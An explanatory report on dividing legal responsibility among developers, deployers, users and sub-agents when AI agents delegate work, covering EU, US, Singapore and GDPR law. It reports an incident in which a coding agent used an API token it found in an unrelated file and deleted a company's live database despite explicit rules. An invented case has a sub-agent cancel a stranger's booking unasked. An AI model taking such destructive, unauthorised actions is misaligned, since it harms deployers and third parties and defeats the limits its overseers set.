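# Who is responsible when AI agents delegate: developers, deployers, users and sub-agents

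## Who takes part when an AI agent delegates work, and what does responsibility mean here?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. It may search the web, run code, make bookings or send payments. It often calls programs that other firms supply, and it can hand parts of the work to other AI agents, some run by firms the user has never heard of. Any such chain of delegation involves a developer, which trained the model; a system builder, which combined the model with tools and standing instructions to make an agent; a deployer, which uses the agent or offers it to the public; and a user, who sets the task. When the chain causes harm, it is often unclear which of them should be held responsible.

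Legislators wrote most of the relevant law before AI agents began delegating work, so lawyers look for templates in older fields. Data-protection law divides duties between the firm that decides why and how to process personal data and the firms that process it on its behalf. The law of agency, which covers people and companies but not software, settles when one person's act binds another. Rules for online intermediaries partly shield services from liability for other people's content that they carry or store. Developers also train AI models to rank instructions from different sources, and that ranking need not match how the law divides responsibility.

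An incident in April 2026 shows how many firms one mistake can involve. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials. According to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), the agent then deleted a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, and with it the company's live database. The deletion took about nine seconds. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent used an API token (a digital key that lets one program act on another) that it had found in an unrelated file. Some rental companies could not find the records of customers arriving to collect cars.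 Railway later restored the data.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed a whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it built safeguards, and contacted lawyers. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had held a token with full permissions. Railway's own post-mortem, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, concedes that a person who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that sent the same command through the API could not undo it. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's set-up process made that kind the easiest to create. A narrower token, a confirmation step or a delay would probably have prevented the loss, and different firms controlled those precautions.

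When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced an apology listing the rules it had broken. Live Science cautions that such text comes from patterns in training data and the conversation rather than an understanding of consequences. The apology also has no legal value, because AI agents are neither human nor legal persons and nobody can meaningfully hold them to account. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media and communications regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts from this point. Responsibility therefore falls on some person or firm, or the loss stays with whoever suffered it.

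### How delegation works

OpenAI documents one version in detail in the guide to a feature that lets its models create and coordinate sub-agents. A lead agent (OpenAI calls it the "root agent") receives the user's task and the system builder's standing instructions. The agent splits the task into parts and may need a tool for a part it handles itself. If the system builder defined the tool, the agent only writes a request that names the tool and the inputs. The system builder's own program carries out the request and returns the result. Ordinary code in that program can therefore check an amount, ask a human or refuse before the request takes effect.

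To delegate part of its work, the lead agent creates a sub-agent and assigns it a task. It can then send the sub-agent more information, give it further work, interrupt it or wait for it to finish. Each sub-agent has its own context, the text available to the model as it works. OpenAI presents this as an advantage because it keeps unrelated work from interfering. But the sub-agent may never receive a limit that the lead agent leaves out when handing over the task. Finally, the lead agent combines the results into one answer.

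Sub-agents can create their own sub-agents. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how many levels of sub-agents a run may have or how many agents it may create in total. The system builder can cap only the number of agents active at once, and the default cap is three. The builder can also add an instruction that encourages delegation, or one that discourages it unless the user asks for it. Every agent in the run can call the same tools.

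All of this happens inside one firm's set-up, with one model and one set of tools, but hand-overs between firms are looser. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to recruit other AI systems as assistants among the features that define an AI agent. It distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, the AI agent's freedom to choose the means. Recruiting a sub-agent is a choice of means, so an AI agent can do it without any person's approval, and the sub-agent may be untrustworthy. IMDA expects AI agents to interact increasingly across enterprises. An outside sub-agent may run on another developer's model, under standing instructions that the first firm has never seen, and the first firm may see only the output.

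### What each party controls and knows

IMDA drew its list of actors from a working group of more than 20 people, mostly lawyers, academics and company counsel, who met between March and May 2026. The main text lists seven types of actor, while a working document in the annex lists nine because it separates the firms that supply and run "orchestration", the software that routes a task from one step to the next. The table condenses the longer list.

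| Party | Controls | Does not control | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safety tests, built-in guardrails, permitted uses | How others adapt, prompt and use the model | Biased or incorrect training data, weak filters |
| Tool provider | The tool's code, access rules and rate limits | When an agent calls the tool, and in what context | Coding faults, excessive permissions, outages |
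| Platform provider (hosts the workshop where others build agents) | Terms of use, the models and applications on offer | The finished agent and its use | Harmful models or applications on the platform |
| Orchestration provider | Routing logic, default guardrails | The workflow a customer defines, the tools it connects | Wrong tool or sequence, carrying on after a critical failure |
| Orchestration operator | Daily settings, approvals, pausing, logs | The underlying model's behaviour | Over-broad permissions, no approval thresholds |
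| System builder | The agent's design, standing instructions, choice of tools | How the deployer uses the agent, the deployer's data | Design and security flaws |
| Deployer | Permissions, human oversight, use policies | Design flaws, tool outages | Wrong use case, no regular monitoring |
| User | The task and its limits, approvals | Design flaws, tool outages | Accepting results unchecked, skipping a required review |
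| Outsider | Very little, beyond challenging a decision or seeking a remedy | The entire chain | Giving wrong information to a firm whose agent relies on it |

IMDA offers these as archetypes, not legal definitions, and one company can fill several roles. In the PocketOS incident, Anthropic was the developer, Cursor's maker was the system builder and PocketOS was the deployer. Railway's interface served as a tool, whether or not Railway meant an AI agent to use it that way. The rental companies' customers were outsiders.

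The table fits a chain that people assemble in advance. It has no row for a firm whose AI agent is recruited by another agent halfway through a task. In relation to the lead agent, that firm resembles a tool provider, but it is also the system builder and deployer of its own agent, responsible for the agent's standing instructions, permissions and oversight. How the firm is classified matters because the table assigns much less responsibility to tool providers.

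Knowledge, like control, is unevenly distributed along the chain. Reed and colleagues write that developers are aware of their models' limits and known failure modes, but not of how others will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting in which harm occurs, but are often smaller and less technically able than the developer. Users understand best what they want the system for, but may know nothing of the faults that others found earlier. Warnings are not passed on because firms keep information confidential, because they do not realise that they have created a risk, or because the risk comes from the way two components interact and appears only in use. IMDA adds that an agent's memory, tools and outside connections combine in ways that the model's developer will not have tested.

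Reed and colleagues conclude from this that responsibility should follow each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the regulated business that uses the AI still primarily responsible. Their argument is strongest against making one party responsible for everything. It helps less in deciding individual cases, because the four factors can point to different firms. At PocketOS, Railway knew that its API carried out deletions immediately, the token was on a PocketOS machine, and Anthropic had shaped the behaviour of the model that searched for a fix. Both papers would have developers bear part of the responsibility, even though Microsoft funds the research project behind Reed and colleagues' paper, and IMDA's group included staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta but nobody from a consumer organisation.

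### Duty, liability and authority

People who argue about who is "responsible" for an AI agent can mean quite different things by the word.

Responsibility may mean a duty that someone owes before anything goes wrong, such as testing the model, narrowing the permissions, keeping a log or asking before deleting. Reed and colleagues write mainly about such duties, which a regulator can enforce before anyone has suffered a loss.

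Responsibility may mean liability, the obligation to pay afterwards, which is IMDA's subject. Its working group agreed that liability should hold those at fault to account, compensate victims and deter careless conduct without discouraging innovation. These aims do not always favour the same rule. A victim is most likely to get compensation from a defendant who is solvent and easy to sue, but that defendant may have done nothing wrong. The group therefore compared negligence, which requires proof of fault, with strict liability, which does not.

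Or they may mean authority, the standing to tell the model what to do. Developers mostly settle this through training and published rules on whose instructions prevail. Having authority does not guarantee that the model will obey. Crane wrote that PocketOS had configured the coding agent with explicit safety rules, but the deletion went ahead anyway.

The three don't always go together. A firm can breach a duty and owe nothing because no harm followed, or owe a great deal under strict liability without having breached any duty. A user may have the right to set a spending limit but no practical way to make a sub-agent respect it. So whoever ranks highest in the model's order of instructions doesn't necessarily have to pay for what goes wrong, and having to pay doesn't necessarily mean that someone should have made the final decision.

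### Four tests for a template

A rule that lawyers borrow from another field has to do four things if it is to work for a chain of AI agents.

1. It must name a responsible party for every link, including the firm behind a sub-agent. IMDA's group warned that even with all the facts on the table it may be unclear who is to blame, or in what proportion.
2. That party must be able to prevent the harm. This does not require a view inside the model. A deployer that cannot explain an agent's behaviour can still withhold the keys to its live database.
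3. The victim must be able to find that party and reach it, which takes a name, a legal claim and a defendant with money. Contracts often fail here, because ordinarily only those who signed can enforce them. Proving which link failed is a further difficulty.
4. The rule must survive links that software chooses while the task runs. A rule that presupposes a signed agreement, or a list of subcontractors drawn up in advance, may have nothing to attach to when an AI agent picks its helper in seconds.

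The firm that could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost is often not the one the victim can most easily claim against. The victim may never have heard of that firm and may know only the one whose name is on the product, which had little to do with the failure. One solution is to let the victim claim from the named firm and give that firm recourse, the right to recover a share of what it paid from the others at fault. Recourse helps only if the firm that paid can identify and reach those others.

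### Maya's hotel room

An invented case illustrates the tests. Maya asks a travel assistant run by a company named Northway to book a hotel room for no more than €1,000. Northway built the assistant on a model that Arden trained, so Arden is the developer and Northway is both system builder and deployer. Northway has given the assistant a standing instruction to favour partner hotels.

The assistant acts as the lead agent. It searches a public registry, where firms list AI agents for others to call, and picks a sub-agent run by another firm, Sela. No one at Northway takes part in the choice. The assistant gives the sub-agent a scan of Maya's passport but leaves out the price limit. Sela's sub-agent books a non-refundable room at €2,400. To free the room, it cancels a stranger's booking, which costs the stranger €600. Sela later reuses the passport scan for its own marketing, and the scan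 leaks.

Maya has paid €1,400 more than she allowed. Sela can reply that its sub-agent never received a limit. That points back to Northway, whose assistant left the limit out and whose software could have checked the hand-over. Nobody asked for the other booking to be cancelled, and Sela's sub-agent cancelled it. The stranger has no contract with Northway, Sela or Arden and may not know that any of them exists. The marketing was a business decision by Sela, and a subcontractor that used no AI could have made the same one.

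Arden doesn't deal with Maya or the stranger, but the way it trained the assistant affects how reliably the assistant passes on a user's limits when it delegates work, and what it does when instructions conflict. Northway's preference for partner hotels is compatible with Maya's €1,000 limit as long as a partner hotel has a room at that price. If none does, the assistant has to choose whether to put the preference or the limit first.

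## What do laws written for AI already require of each party?

Some legislatures have begun to write rules specifically for AI, and these mostly impose duties that apply before any harm occurs. The EU's AI Act is the broadest. Colorado has a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027, a bill before the US Senate deals directly with consumers' AI agents, and Singapore has published voluntary guidance.

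### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. Under Article 3, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Whoever markets a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) is the provider of that model. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

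In the travel case, Arden is the provider of a model, and Northway is the provider of an AI system, its assistant, and probably the deployer as well. Maya is booking a room for herself, so she has no duties under the Act. If she were booking for work, her employer would be a deployer. Reed and colleagues find this vocabulary unhelpful. They use a separate term, absent from the Act, for a firm that adapts a model to a narrower use.

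The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. These include AI for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and check before release that it complies with the Act. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

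These roles can shift under Article 25. A firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then loses that role for that system. It must still give the new provider information and technical access, unless it had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

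Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party whose AI system, tools, services, components or processes it uses or integrates. The agreement must specify the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

Article 53 applies to developers such as Arden, even if no one uses their model for a high-risk purpose. They must keep technical documentation, explain the model's capabilities and limits to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

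### What applies in December 2026

The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It moved the start date for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026). The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) puts the delay at 16 months for those uses and 12 months for regulated products, and adds that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. The transparency duties in Article 50 kept their original date, according to the law firm COBALT (2026).

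| Rules | Who bears the duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | In force. Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material began on 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models (Article 53) | Developers | In force since August 2025, with a transition period for older models |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Providers, and deployers for some content | In force since 2 August 2026 |
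| High-risk uses in Annex III, including Articles 25 and 26 | Providers, deployers and suppliers | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | The same parties | From August 2028 |

Articles 25 and 26 of the Act, which cover chains of firms in the most detail, will not apply to anyone for another year.

### Is Sela a provider, a supplier or neither?

If Sela built its sub-agent and offers it in the EU under its own name, Sela is the provider, no matter whose software calls the sub-agent. To that extent, the Act works well even when software chose the sub-agent, because the sub-agent still has a named provider.

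That party owes little. Hotel booking is not among the uses in Annex III, so Articles 25 and 26 would not apply to this chain even after December 2027. Article 50 requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI system. This covers Northway's assistant but may not cover Sela's sub-agent, which exchanged messages with another program.

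Under Article 53, Arden has to explain its model's limits to Northway, and whichever developer supplies Sela has to do the same for Sela, but Northway and Sela don't have to tell each other anything. Nothing in the Act required Northway's assistant to pass on the €1,000 limit, or Sela's sub-agent to check before it cancelled a stranger's room. The Act also doesn't compensate Maya or the stranger, who would have to rely on other law, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

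The analysis would change if the task were different. Suppose that in 2028 Northway runs an assistant that screens job applicants, and the assistant hires Sela's sub-agent to rank their CVs. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so Northway is the provider of a high-risk system. Sela seems to be a third party under Article 25(4), because it supplies a service that the system uses. But that article requires a written agreement, and the assistant picked Sela in seconds, which left no time to negotiate one. Terms that every firm accepts on joining the registry might meet the requirement if they were specific enough. Otherwise Northway could comply only by limiting its assistant to suppliers it already had agreements with, which would remove much of the benefit of a public registry.

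Under the rule on changes of purpose, a company could become the provider of another company's system without any of its staff deciding to change the system's purpose. If Sela offers its sub-agent for general research and Northway's assistant sends it CVs to rank, the assistant has arguably turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one, and Northway could become the sub-agent's provider for that use.

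Substantial modification is no easier to apply. The Act defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Northway could describe recruiting sub-agents as a planned feature, but it would then have to assess a system whose parts it can't list. Even without new parts, an agent's behaviour can shift as its interactions accumulate. Reed and colleagues borrow the term "runtime behavioural drift" for this.

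In a 2026 blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that the pairing of provider and deployer assumes a person authorised a particular AI system to act and its developer is identifiable. Both assumptions can fail when an agent from one company hands work to a second company's agent, which calls a third. A deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. She makes the same criticism of California's AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously.

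Her criticism fits Article 25(4) very well but Article 3 less well, since Sela remains a provider no matter how the assistant found it. Under Article 3, the difficulty is proving that the sub-agent was Sela's. Srinivasan proposes, among other things, a common identity standard that would make each agent in a chain traceable to a firm.

The European Commission could settle some of this through guidance. Paul, Weiss (2026) reports that it has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk and on the transparency duties. The high-risk guidelines matter for a general assistant that may book a hotel one minute and sort job applications the next. The code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission's AI Office in 2025 treats a model's access to tools, including other AI systems, as a possible source of systemic risk. Developers of the most capable models who sign the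 code agree to consider that access. This commitment could apply to Arden, but it doesn't determine who is responsible for a sub-agent that the assistant recruits.

### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026 (CBS News, 2026). Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the new law as lighter, with some of the earlier duties on developers and deployers removed.

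The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's access to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Travel is not on the list, so the law does not cover Maya's booking.

Developers must tell deployers what the system is for, which uses they know to be harmful, what kinds of data they trained it on and how to monitor it. They must also give notice of material updates. Deployers must tell the person affected that they use the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain its part in the decision. The person can then have inaccurate data corrected and ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable.

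The law does not mention AI agents or sub-agents, but it defines developers to include firms that make components for covered systems. If a landlord's AI agent is screening an applicant and recruits Sela's sub-agent to score the applicant's payment history, the landlord is the deployer. Sela may be a developer if it designed or marketed the sub-agent for that kind of work. However, the law exempts component makers that have no "actual knowledge" that their component ended up in a covered system.

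That exemption makes sense for a firm that sells a general software library. It suits a registry of AI agents less well, because a firm that never checks who calls its agent, or why, has a stronger claim to the exemption than a firm that does. It is also unclear whether Sela has actual knowledge of something that only its sub-agent has read. If Sela sells the sub-agent as a complete tenant-screening product, it will have a harder time claiming the exemption for components.

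The Colorado General Assembly also required courts hearing discrimination claims under the state's existing laws to divide responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The wording is plural, so a court could divide responsibility among several firms in a chain. A developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Contract terms that shift a firm's liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other party are generally void. Enforcement is weaker for the disclosure duties, because only the attorney general can enforce them and, until 2030, a firm will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first.

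### The AI AGENT Act

The bill closest to Maya's case is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner's office released as a discussion draft in June. Its main purpose is to promote competition. It would give people the right to send an AI agent of their choice to any online platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, and require the platform to admit the agent on the same terms as the user. The firm offering the agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) lists travel booking among the intended uses.

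In return for access, the agent would owe the user duties like those of a trustee. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, or use the user's data for advertising. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and the user could not waive these duties.

The draft also bars an agent from transferring the user's authority to another entity, or to an AI system that another entity operates, without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization". Whoever receives the authority then owes the user the same duties to the same extent. Sub-agents operated by the same firm as the agent seem to fall outside the rule.

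If this had applied to Maya's booking, Northway's assistant would have needed her permission before bringing in Sela. Once she gave it, Sela's sub-agent would have had a duty to respect her directions, though it is less clear what happens if nobody passed them on. Sela's use of the passport scan for marketing would have been a breach. Northway's preference for partner hotels would also have been a breach if it cost Maya money for Northway's benefit.

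But the draft places these duties on the agent itself. The firm behind it only has to take reasonable measures to make the agent comply, and its agents' violations count against it only when they form a pattern or practice, so one bad booking probably wouldn't count. The stranger is covered even less, because the duties protect users. According to the sponsor's summary, the FTC is to develop proposals for preventing harm from agents' mistakes, but only harm to businesses and the government.

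Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes most of the same duties in the introduced version but does not mention the rule on sub-agents, though its summary may be selective. The firm finds nothing in the bill on how to divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and agent providers when, for example, a request to "book a good hotel in New York" ends in a much more expensive booking than the user expected. The bill was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote in July.

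### Singapore's voluntary framework

A consent rule like the one in Warner's draft works only if people read what they approve. If an assistant asked Maya about every hand-over, she might soon start approving them without looking. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, raises this concern about alert fatigue in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It advises firms to reserve human approval for significant steps, such as irreversible actions and payments, and to let users set their own thresholds. Sela's non-refundable booking would have qualified as both an irreversible action and a payment.

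Under the framework, the organisation deploying an agent remains accountable for what the agent does. Within that organisation, senior managers decide what agents may be used for and what data they may access. Product teams design, test and monitor them, security teams set the protections, and the staff who use them follow the usage policies and report faults. The deployer should use contracts to set the security, performance and data protection obligations of outside model developers, tool providers and firms that sell agent platforms.

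IMDA acknowledges that current systems for checking identity and permissions assume a single, known individual and struggle when agents create sub-agents. In the meantime, it says each agent should have its own identity, tied where necessary to a supervising agent, a person or a department. Firms should record every delegation of authority. A user should not be able to give an agent more permissions than the user has.

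This advice assumes that the deployer knows its suppliers. Under the framework, if a contract leaves gaps or an outside product offers too little control, the deployer should reconsider, look for an alternative or limit what the agent can do, such as by withholding sensitive data. Northway had no contract with Sela, so it should at least have kept Maya's passport scan out of the hand-over. The framework sets no penalty for firms that ignore this advice.

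## Who decides and who acts on instructions under data-protection law?

Singapore's advice to keep sensitive data out of a hand-over is voluntary. In the EU, any firm that handles Maya's passport scan has binding duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since May 2018, the GDPR has applied to almost every automated use of information about an identifiable person, though it does not mention AI agents. Regulators and courts work out each firm's duties by asking who decided that the data should be used and who only carried out that decision.

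### Controllers, processors and joint controllers

Article 4(7) defines a controller as the person or body that "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. Processing includes collecting, storing, looking up, passing on and deleting data. Under Article 4(8), a processor is a person or body that processes personal data on a controller's behalf. If two or more controllers jointly determine the purposes and means, Article 26 makes them joint controllers.

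Controllers have most of the duties. A controller needs a lawful ground for the processing, must tell people about it, may use no more data than it needs, and must be able to prove that it complies. A processor must follow the controller's instructions under a written contract and keep the data secure, and regulators can fine it if it doesn't. Joint controllers must agree on who does what, but the people whose data they hold can exercise their rights against any of them, whatever the agreement says.

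The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains how to apply these definitions in *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). The roles depend on what each party actually does, so a firm that decides why and how to process personal data is a controller even if its contract calls it a processor. The contract still counts as evidence, and regulators can follow it if there is no reason to doubt that it reflects reality. The same firm can be a controller for one operation and a processor for another.

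A party can be the controller even if it has less bargaining power than the other. In one of the Board's examples, a company stores its customers' data with a large cloud provider, which offers a standard storage service on terms the company cannot negotiate. The company is still the controller because it chose the service for its own purposes. The provider is a processor as long as it only stores the data on the company's behalf and follows the company's instructions.

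### Essential and non-essential means

Only a controller can decide the purpose of processing. Decisions about the means are harder to assign, because a processor needs some freedom to do its job. The Board therefore says that the controller must decide the essential means: which data to process, whose data they are, how long to keep them and who may have access. The controller can leave non-essential means to the processor, including practical matters such as the choice of software or the details of security.

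The Board illustrates the difference with an employer that hires a payroll firm. The employer specifies whom to pay, how much, by what date and how long to keep the records. The payroll firm is still a processor even though it chooses its own software and decides which of its staff have access. The firm then sends the payment details to a bank. The bank is a separate controller because it decides, independently of the employer, which data it needs and how long to store them.

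Like the bank, travel businesses often use personal data for their own business. When a travel agency sends its customers' details to an airline and a hotel chain to make reservations, the Board therefore treats all three as separate controllers. If they build a shared booking platform, agree on what it will store and who can see it, and pool their customers' data for joint marketing, they become joint controllers for the platform and the marketing. Each remains the sole controller for everything else it does.

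### How the Court of Justice widened joint control

The EU's highest court has interpreted joint control broadly, mostly in cases where a firm said someone else was handling the data. The first three judgments below concern the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the definition of a controller has not changed.

In *Wirtschaftsakademie*, a German education company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook put cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company free, anonymous statistics about the visitors under non-negotiable terms. The regional data-protection authority ordered the company to deactivate the page because neither it nor Facebook had told visitors about the data collection. The company replied that it had not commissioned the processing and could not influence it. According to the press release *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), the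 Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook, and that using another firm's platform did not excuse it. The company had helped to determine why and how Facebook processed visitors' data by setting parameters for the statistics, such as its target audience.

Five weeks later the Court decided *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), which concerned Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland. Members who preached from door to door made notes about the people they met, without those people's consent. The notes included names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances. The Court's press release *A religious community, such as the Jehovah’s Witnesses, is a controller* (2018) explains that the community could still be a joint controller because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. This was so even if only the preachers could see the notes,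 as the community said, and even if it had given no written instructions about them.

*Door-to-door Preaching and Classification as a Data Controller* (2018), a commentary from the technology-law society SCL, warned that the judgment arguably supported an "Oprah effect", in which everyone who touches data becomes a controller. It added that the Court's position was more nuanced, since the Court had said that joint controllers can be involved at different stages and to different degrees, and so need not be equally responsible.

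The Court set a clearer limit in *Fashion ID* (2019), under which responsibility has to be worked out separately for each stage of processing. An online clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. As the Board summarises the judgment, the retailer was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, because it had chosen to embed the button and both firms benefited commercially. It was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it had no part in deciding that.

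In *IAB Europe* (2024), the Court applied both ideas to an organisation that only wrote rules. IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising, had designed a framework that websites and advertising firms use to record whether a visitor consents to tracking. The Court held that such an association can be a joint controller with its members, even without direct access to the data, if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so helps to determine the purposes and means. The association is not automatically a controller when other firms later use the recorded preferences to target advertising.

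*IAB Europe* matters for AI agents because firms are starting to agree on common ways for agents to find each other and exchange data. In Maya's case, the company that runs the public registry never sees the passport scan, but it could be a joint controller for the exchange if, for its own reasons, it requires agents to exchange identity documents in a certain way. The judgment would be much harder to apply to a registry that only lists names and addresses. The Court continued in this direction in *Russmedia* (2025), holding that an online marketplace was a controller of personal data in its users' advertisements.

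### What regulators say about AI agents

In Maya's case, Northway's assistant chose Sela and attached the passport scan. Decisions about which data to send and who may receive them are decisions about essential means, which the Board reserves for a controller. But the assistant can't be a controller, because it isn't a person or an organisation. Two national regulators published their views on this problem early in 2026.

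Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, treats an AI agent as a means of processing that a controller has chosen. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), it recommends first considering how the same task would be done without AI. Its example is an agent that notices a business trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, checks transport routes and makes the bookings. An office assistant could do the same work, as could an outside travel agency acting as the employer's processor. Data-protection law applies to the trip in the same way in all three cases. Once the employer has worked out the roles on that basis, it can consider what is specific to the agent, such as the data the agent keeps in memory.

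The guidance then covers the outside services an agent might use. The table gives the role the AEPD assigns to each.

| What happens | Role of the outside service |
|---|---|
| The agent looks up non-personal information, such as opening hours, and the service can't link the request to a user | None |
| The agent sends non-personal text for translation or analysis, and the service links it to a user in order to remember the context | Processor |
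| The agent sends personal data to such a service as part of the task | Processor |
| The agent obtains personal data from the records of a public authority or another organisation | Separate controller |
| A clinic's agent sends details of a patient's treatment costs to the insurer | Separate controller |
| Another firm supplies the whole agent as a service | Processor |

The table is a starting point, but not every supplier of a complete agent will be a processor. In the Board's example, a company books airport transfers through a taxi service and gives it each passenger's name. The taxi service designed its own booking platform and decides what data to collect and how long to keep them, so it is a controller even though it acts at the company's request. A firm that sells an AI travel agent to employers could be in much the same position. To be a processor, the firm would have to let each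 employer decide the essential means.

The AEPD also expects the controller to map the flow of data, identify every third party involved and determine each one's role. When an agent chooses services while it works, the controller can do this only if someone has limited the choice beforehand. The AEPD therefore suggests catalogues of approved services and limits on which services an agent can reach.

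The UK's version of the GDPR has the same division between controllers and processors. In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report, *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*. The report is not binding, and the ICO expressly says it is not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO says that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information and cannot blame their agents for errors.

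The ICO adds that members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to set up and maintain controls for an agent that works faster than they can follow. Suppliers therefore need to govern their agents properly before selling them and make sure the agents suit the customer. This is a reason not to leave everything to Maya, but it doesn't settle whether Northway or Arden should do the work. The ICO's summary lists identifying the controllers and processors along the supply chain as one of the new risks that AI agents create.

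Both regulators are clear that some organisation must be responsible, however autonomous the agent is. Which organisation that is depends on what each one decides, so neither regulator can give a general answer.

### Maya and the household exemption

Maya is the person whose data the others are processing, so she has rights and no duties over her own passport data. If she also uploads her sister's passport and asks for two rooms, she may be a controller, because she is then deciding why an AI agent should use someone else's personal data.

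Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts her because the regulation does not apply to a private individual who processes data in the course of a purely personal or household activity. In *Jehovan todistajat*, the Court interpreted the same exemption in the 1995 directive strictly. It covers only activities within the private or family life of the person processing the data. That person loses the exemption if they set out to make data available to an unlimited number of people, or if the activity extends even partly into public space and so is directed outwards from their private setting. The Court found that preaching to strangers was directed outwards, and that freedom of religion did not make it a household activity.

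A family hotel booking should qualify for the exemption, even though an AI agent contacts several companies to make it, because people have always had to give hotels their travel companions' names. The exemption would be less certain to apply if Maya asked the assistant to find strangers who might share the cost, and it searched social media and compiled profiles of 200 of them. That would reach well beyond her private life, even if she saw it as part of planning her holiday. The AEPD excludes domestic use of AI agents from its guidance but notes that such use may also raise compliance questions.

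The exemption does not protect the companies. Under Recital 18 of the GDPR, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal or household processing. Northway therefore still has its duties even though its customer was on holiday.

### Northway as controller

Maya set the task, but she didn't decide what information the assistant would ask for, how long Northway would keep it or which kinds of firm could receive it. Northway decided these things when it designed the service, or left them to the assistant. This weakens any argument that Northway is only Maya's processor because it carried out her instructions. The Board also expects that a company that processes data when dealing with its own customers will usually be a controller.

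Northway can be a controller even though nobody there saw the scan or knew that the assistant had sent it. Under *Wirtschaftsakademie* and *Jehovan todistajat*, a controller need not have access to the data. The Board adds that an organisation can be a controller even if it wrongly believed that it was not processing personal data.

If Maya were travelling for work and her employer had bought the assistant for its staff, the employer would be a controller for arranging the trip. Northway would be a processor if the employer set the purposes and essential means, but a controller in its own right if Northway made those decisions itself, as the taxi service did. Northway could therefore have a different role for each kind of customer while running the same software for both.

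### Arden as processor, until it trains on the data

Arden's role depends first on where the model runs. If Northway runs a copy on its own servers, Arden receives no data about Maya and has no role in processing it. Training the original model may have involved other people's data, but that is a separate operation with its own controller.

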